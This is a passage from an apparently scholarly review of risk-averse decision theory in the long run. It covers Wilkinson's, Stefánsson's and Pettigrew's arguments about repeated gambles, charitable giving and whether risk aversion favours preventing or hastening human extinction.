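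How much this matters again depends on the numbers. With r(p) = p², the donor chooses A′ over B unless she has at least roughly 735,000 further decisions ahead of her, which would take far longer than a human life. With √v, about 200 further decisions are enough for her to choose B if she has cured nobody yet.

The other alternative is self-predictive choice, which the philosopher Frank Jackson has defended. The agent treats her own future choices as uncertain, without assuming that she will choose well, and picks the best option given her predictions about them. Suppose she must choose between A and B now and again later, and thinks she is equally likely to choose either one the second time. If she chooses A now, she has a 50% chance of curing two people in total, a 49.5% chance of curing one, and a 0.5% chance of curing 102. If she chooses B now, she has a 49% chance of curing nobody, a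 49.5% chance of curing one person, and about a 1.5% chance of curing more than a hundred.

Her uncertainty about her own later choices therefore acts as a later risk, even though one of the options carries no risk. With r(p) = p², about 161,000 later decisions of this kind would lead her to choose B now. If she were nearly certain that she would always choose A, it would take about eight million.

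### The last decisions

No risks follow the agent's final decision, so Wilkinson concludes that under either rule she must judge her options in isolation. A risk-averse theory can then differ from risk neutrality on any pair of options where the two would differ in a one-off choice. The same is often true of the few decisions before the last, particularly when the stakes are high. An elderly philanthropist deciding where to leave her money may rationally prefer the charity that is certain to do some good. Wilkinson notes that this fits the usual advice to move savings into safer investments as retirement approaches, and makes sense of that advice even for someone who values every dollar equally.

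The conclusion holds for REU theory with linear utility, because cures already achieved add the same amount to both options and so don't affect the last choice. It is less secure for EU theory. If the value of an outcome includes what the donor has already achieved, she doesn't judge her last donation in isolation. A donor with the utility function √v who has already cured more than about 2,500 people will then choose B over A even in her final decision. She would be most cautious early in life, when she has achieved little. The end-of-life exception applies to her only if Wilkinson leaves past achievements out of the value that her utility function measures.

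Resolute choice, as he defines it, has no such exception. The dying philanthropist makes her last decision according to the plan she made at the start, even though she knows how her earlier gifts turned out and is uncertain only about this one. Many people find this hard to accept.

### The tragedy of the risk averse

Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, accepts this criticism of resolute choice and draws a stronger conclusion from it. He returns to Samuelson's colleague and supposes that the bets come one at a time. The colleague knows there will be a hundred and learns the result of each before the next. He can intend to accept tomorrow's bet, but he can't make that choice until tomorrow. So Stefánsson divides him into a hundred "time-slices", one for each bet, and treats them as players in a game.

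The hundredth slice refuses because no bets follow his. Every earlier slice then refuses too, by the same backward reasoning as the donor's. The first might gladly have accepted if he could have counted on the others to do the same. The last slice is like a player in a prisoner's dilemma. He would rather they all accept than all refuse, but whatever the others do, he does better by refusing. The result resembles the tragedy of the commons, in which herders, each acting in their own interest, ruin the pasture they share.

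With r(p) = p², the colleague would pay more than $4,000 to bind himself to accept all hundred bets, which Stefánsson compares to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast. He would also accept them if he could buy them as one package. Without either option, he refuses every bet, whether he thinks about his whole future or only about today. This answers Thoma's complaint that his behaviour depends on how he frames the choice.

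Stefánsson does not think the colleague is irrational. He holds that choosing against one's present preference can never be rational, and he argues that anyone who recommends resolute choice here should also recommend it to separate people in a prisoner's dilemma. A few philosophers, such as Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, accept that implication, but most do not. If Stefánsson is right, risk aversion survives the long run far better than Wilkinson claims, though with results that the risk-averse person herself regrets.

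However, the tragedy arises only if each refusal leaves no risk behind, as in the donor's choice between A and B. Real people have other risks, and the table above shows that a small amount of background risk can change the outcome for an agent with r(p) = p². If the colleague has unrelated investments whose value is uncertain by more than about $89, even his last slice accepts the bet. A more cautious person would need more background risk, but the backward reasoning cannot begin until we know that the last slice refuses.

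It also requires the chooser to know which bet will be the last of its kind. Thoma points out that people rarely know this, and that a sophisticated chooser may accept a bet if she thinks enough others are likely to follow. The colleague with r(p) = p² needs only a 42% chance that one more bet will come and that he will accept it. But he may still refuse, even if more bets are likely. If he expects to refuse the later bets, he has reason to refuse this one, so his expectation is self-fulfilling.

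Wilkinson also objects that Samuelson and Stefánsson both assume an EU maximiser's willingness to take another bet cannot depend on what she already has, which would make her absolute risk aversion constant. This objection is mistaken. They assume only that she would refuse the bet at every level of wealth she might reach, and her absolute risk aversion can vary a good deal within that limit. For example, if her utility function is −e^(−0.005w) − e^(−0.01w), where w is her wealth in dollars, her absolute risk aversion falls steadily from 0.01 towards 0.005 as she gets richer, but she still refuses Samuelson's bet at every level of wealth. By Samuelson's proof she also refuses every series of such bets, although Theorem 1 implies that she should accept a long one. In any case, the colleague in the tragedy is not an EU maximiser, because Stefánsson gives him a pair of preferences that EU theory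 rules out.

### Reception

No sustained rebuttal of Wilkinson's paper has come to light. PhilPapers lists two works that cite it, and neither disputes its argument. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, examines a conflict between promoting people's welfare and respecting their attitudes to risk. One could avoid the conflict by insisting that only risk neutrality is rational. Cibinel mentions Zhao as a defender of that view and cites Wilkinson for the point that Zhao's argument covers only some cases. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, discusses how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true, and borrows Wilkinson's explanation of how utility differs from value.

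Thoma's later paper, *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), does not discuss Wilkinson either. It is about whose attitude to risk we should follow when we choose for someone else, and it assumes that rational people may differ in how risk-averse they are. Its opening example is a patient with a life-threatening condition who can choose a treatment that shortens their life by two years for certain or one with a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen. The expected loss is smaller with the second treatment, 1.8 years against 2, but the paper treats both choices as intuitively permissible. Few people face such a choice more than once, and the years at stake are a large part of what the patient has left, so this is the kind of case in which Wilkinson expects risk aversion to survive.

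## Whether to spend on preventing human extinction

Wilkinson's results bear on human extinction and longtermism, though his paper discusses neither. Longtermism is the view that our most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to make that future go well. A donor who might pay to prevent extinction faces enormous stakes, in a choice that can hardly come up many times.

The usual argument for longtermism relies on expected value. A long future could contain so many good lives that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more, in expectation, than anything else the money could do. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), Richard Pettigrew finds that a risk-averse donor may instead have reason to hasten extinction. He thinks this conclusion must be wrong, but he can't say where the argument for it fails.

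### Four possible futures

Pettigrew's model measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The best future has ten billion people living such lives for a billion years, and the worst has the same number suffering for the same length of time. The "ordinary" future covers everything in between, from a long mediocre future to a shorter happy one.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
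| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Ordinary | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which seeks a painless end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise with the first donation and fall with the second, in proportion to their original values.

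A risk-neutral donor chooses the Happy Future Fund, which adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation. If the same money could save a hundred young children, it would add only about 7,000 ordinary life-years.

A donor with r(p) = p² ranks the charities in the opposite order. Her risk function gives the best future a weight of 1 in 10 billion and the worst a weight of 2 in 10 million. The worst future therefore counts 2,000 times as heavily as the best, although it is a hundred times less likely. Because survival makes both futures more likely, a gift to the Happy Future Fund lowers her score by about 18 million, and a gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about as much.

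She doesn't have to be this cautious. Pettigrew gets the same ranking with r(p) = p^1.5, which values a coin flip between 100 happy lives and none the same as about 35 happy lives for certain. On his figures, any exponent above about 1.41 gives this ranking. He also finds that the ranking holds whatever the initial probability of extinction is.

The ranking depends much more on two other numbers, the probability of the miserable future and the value of the ordinary one. In the model, the miserable future has a probability of 1 in 10 million and is 100 million times as bad as the ordinary future is good. If its probability is instead below about 1 in 100 million, the donor with r(p) = p² prefers the Happy Future Fund. For a far more cautious donor, with r(p) = p¹⁰, the threshold is only slightly lower, at about 1 in 110 million. The ranking also reverses if the ordinary future is worth more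 than a hundred years of very happy life for ten billion people. The model puts it at ten years, which seems low for a future that we are 99% likely to get.

In the model, risk-averse donors' choice depends on the worst future, which hardly affects the risk-neutral calculation. The model does not show that these donors should favour extinction, because nobody can estimate the chance of a billion years of misery to within a factor of ten. Even if the miserable future were impossible, the donor with r(p) = p² would value the gift to the Happy Future Fund at about 2 million life-years instead of a billion, but this is still far more than 7,000.

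### Other people's attitudes to risk

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example about eight climbers roped together. The leader must decide at once whether to go on, knowing that if she falls, she will take the others with her. Five of the eight would accept the risk and three would rather turn back, and he thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when our choices could harm other people, we should use an average of their attitudes to risk that gives extra weight to the cautious. Most people are risk-averse, so even a risk-neutral donor may have to support the Quiet End Foundation.

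The idea comes from Buchak, who holds that when we choose for someone without knowing their attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. The rationale is that we should be able to justify risks to the people who bear them. Andreas Mogensen (2024) argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that this rationale does not support Pettigrew's conclusion.

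Mogensen (2022) gives an example in a draft of the paper. Two people have the same risk function, r(p) = p². We can leave each of them with a welfare of 5, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The coin toss is worth only 2.75 to each, so both would rather we didn't toss. But tossing the coin guarantees a total welfare of 11, compared with 10 if we don't. If we apply their shared risk function to the total, as Pettigrew does with the future of humanity, we toss the coin against the wishes of both.

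Someone who cares only about total welfare may be happy with that result. Without assuming that she is wrong, Mogensen argues that she can't defend the choice as a way of respecting the two people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew replied in 2023 that we owe people a justification only for the risk function we use, because morality settles how good the outcomes are. Mogensen answers that a duty to justify our risk function to others must rest on something besides producing good outcomes. Anyone who accepts such a duty will also find it disrespectful to override what both people want.

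The obvious alternative is to calculate each option's value for each person, using that person's own risk function, and add up the results. In the coin example, this gives 10 for leaving things alone and 5.5 for the toss. But this method fails for extinction, because most of the people concerned exist in only some possible futures. According to Mogensen, someone who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so an option that might prevent her existence has no risk-weighted value for her.

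He also considers a repair that scores each possible population on the assumption that it exists, and then applies the risk function across populations. In one of his cases, two options differ only in that the second adds a person with a life worth living in one of three outcomes. The repaired rule scores the first option at 6.67 and the second at 4.56. The extra person gives two of the outcomes the same population, so the rule groups them and discounts for risk once within the group and again across groups.

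In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) also deny that we must take other people's attitudes to risk into account. They add that the case for doing so is especially weak for future people, because what we do now affects who will exist.

These objections are convincing against the claim that everyone should choose as a risk-averse person would, but they don't help a risk-averse donor decide what to do given her own attitude to risk. She would have an answer if a long-run argument showed that she should choose as a risk-neutral donor would.

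### Only one future

The long-run arguments discussed so far don't show this. Zhao's argument requires independent risks, none of them large enough to dominate the rest, and extinction meets neither condition. If a thousand donors each lower the probability of extinction a little, their bets all depend on the same outcome, so they aren't independent. Extinction also falls under Wilkinson's exception for high stakes. On Pettigrew's figures, the donor with r(p) = p² would prefer the Happy Future Fund only if her other, independent risks had a standard deviation of about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ happy life-years. That equals 17 million years of very happy life for ten billion people, far more than is at stake in anything else she does.

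However, Stefánsson argues in *Longtermism and social risk-taking* that taking a long view should make cautious governments more willing to take risks. He uses "longtermism" more loosely, for the claim that a social planner should judge policies in light of what she expects over the long term. His planner considers a policy that works like Samuelson's bet, with an even chance of losing one unit of total welfare or gaining two. With r(p) = p², she rejects one such policy but accepts a package of three.

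This bundling argument works only if the policies are independent. Three policies that all succeed or fail together score −0.75, so the planner rejects the package. Stefánsson thinks that raising the top rate of tax and legalising recreational drugs are independent enough, but that lifting pandemic restrictions in preschools and lifting them in high schools are not, because if one goes badly the other probably will too. The planner must also be resolute if the policies come up one at a time, but he notes that governments can bind themselves by law, as many do when they give control of interest rates to a central bank.

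His other argument does not depend on a plan, because it concerns risks that society faces whatever the planner does. Suppose total welfare over the coming period will most likely be 100, but could be as low as −5 or as high as 205. With r(p) = p², this future scores 62.03 without the policy and 62.27 with it, so the planner accepts it. If she were certain that total welfare would otherwise be 100, the policy would lower the score to 99.75 and she would reject it. Her decision changes only because of the uncertainty, as it did for the donor with many later risks.

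Stefánsson does not extend either argument to catastrophes. Both rely on the assumption that a policy's possible losses are small compared with the expected future, and that assumption can be false even without a catastrophe. For example, Sweden opened its state-funded school system to private providers in the 1990s. He says most experts now think the reform did harm, but the companies that profit from it lobby to keep it, so the damage may recur generation after generation.

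Wilkinson argues that a long view should make the planner more cautious about extinction. Suppose she can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining two units or causing human extinction, after which she could accept no further policies. If she looks only two policies ahead, she takes the gamble, because she would reject that package of policies anyway and so has little to lose. If she looks a hundred ahead, the package is worth about 41.5 to her and the gamble reduces this to about 11, so she refuses. She has the same attitude to risk as Pettigrew's donor, but she expects a good future if humanity survives, which makes extinction the worst outcome. Whether risk aversion favours preventing extinction therefore depends on whether something worse than extinction could happen.

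Stefánsson's background risks all lie within one society's future. But a donor who thinks that welfare matters equally wherever it occurs should also count the risks of other civilisations, if there are any. Suppose that other civilisations face the same four futures as we do, with the same probabilities, and that their fates are independent of ours. A long run of civilisations could then support risk neutrality about extinction. On Pettigrew's figures, about a thousand of them would be enough for the donor with r(p) = p² to prefer the Happy Future Fund, even though she can't affect any of them, and about ten thousand would be enough with r(p) = p³.

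### Choices as evidence

In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022), Wilkinson also appeals to distant agents, this time to argue that risk aversion collapses. But the argument applies only to people who accept evidential decision theory, on which an agent should weigh everything her choice would be evidence for, including things it doesn't cause. Its rival, causal decision theory, counts only what the choice causes.

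The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so almost always find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

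If the universe contains many agents who think as the donor does and face similar choices, her choice between the certain cure and the lobbying charity is evidence of what they choose. On the evidential theory, she must therefore compare a world in which many agents choose the certain cure with one in which many choose the lobbying. So even a choice she makes only once is in effect repeated, without her needing a lifelong plan.

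If the number of such agents is finite, the earlier limits still apply, and Wilkinson accepts that some risk-averse attitudes will survive, but he underestimates how many. In his example, you can save one person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. He states that after 1,000 repetitions both EU theory with √v and REU theory with r(p) = p² favour the gamble. This is true of EU theory with √v, but REU theory with r(p) = p² favours the gamble only after about 16,500 repetitions.

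The argument is stronger if there are infinitely many similar agents, as several leading cosmological models imply. The total value is then infinite whatever they choose, so Wilkinson compares worlds region by region. One world is better than another if a sphere growing from any starting point eventually contains more value in the first world than in the second, and continues to as it grows. By the law of large numbers, the world in which these agents all take the option with the higher expected value is certain to be better in this sense, and no attitude to risk can justify choosing a result that is certain to be worse. When two options have equal expected value, the method usually can't rank them.

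Wilkinson thinks a 0.001 probability that the universe is infinite is enough, unless the donor's attitude to risk makes her ignore a small chance of an infinite gain. He assumes that value adds up across the universe and counts equally everywhere, and that more agents tend to choose as she does than the opposite. He also requires each choice's outcomes to have limited variance, and the correlation between two agents' results to fade to zero as the distance between them grows.

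For extinction, other people on Earth can't provide the repetitions the argument needs, because they share our future. The repetitions have to come from other civilisations that face similar dangers, which an infinite universe would contain. Pettigrew's model satisfies the limit on variance, because every future in it has a value between −10¹⁹ and 10¹⁹.

The condition on correlation is harder to meet. An asteroid strike on one planet is not evidence about what happens on another far away, but whether a long future is happy or miserable may depend on something more general, such as whether advanced technology tends to produce lasting tyranny. If so, the fate of one civilisation is evidence about all the others, however distant. Averaging over infinitely many civilisations would then remove the effects of local luck but not the risk that most long futures are miserable, so a cautious donor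 could still fear humanity's survival. The same doubt applies to the assumption above that the thousand civilisations are independent.

If the conditions hold, then on Pettigrew's figures an evidentialist should prefer the Happy Future Fund, however risk-averse she is. But she must then give up risk aversion in nearly all her other moral choices, including the choice to pay for the certain cure. Wilkinson leaves open whether this counts in favour of risk neutrality or against evidential decision theory.

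### If the future has no expected value

The law of large numbers also requires each gamble to have a finite expected value. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that humanity's future may not have one. Life may spread to places so far apart that no disaster can reach them all, and settlements may found new ones at least as fast as they die out. Extremely large futures would be unlikely, but not unlikely enough to keep the expected value finite. Since such futures could be good or bad, the calculation has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part, and their sum is undefined. Giving this model any probability above zero makes the expected value of every option undefined.

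The Agnesi game is a simpler gamble with this property. The probabilities of its possible values follow a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails. The average of a million independent plays is exactly as uncertain as a single play, so the average does not converge as the game is repeated. Expected value theory then gives the donor no basis for judging that reducing the risk of extinction is better than doing nothing.

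Risk aversion alone does not solve this problem. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, the Agnesi game scores minus infinity, and so does any option that gives it some probability. Wilkinson shows that a utility function that flattens out for both very good and very bad futures can make the options comparable again, although someone with such a function is risk-seeking about losses. He argues that we don't need such a function, because a suitable extension of expected value theory can compare the options while remaining risk-neutral.
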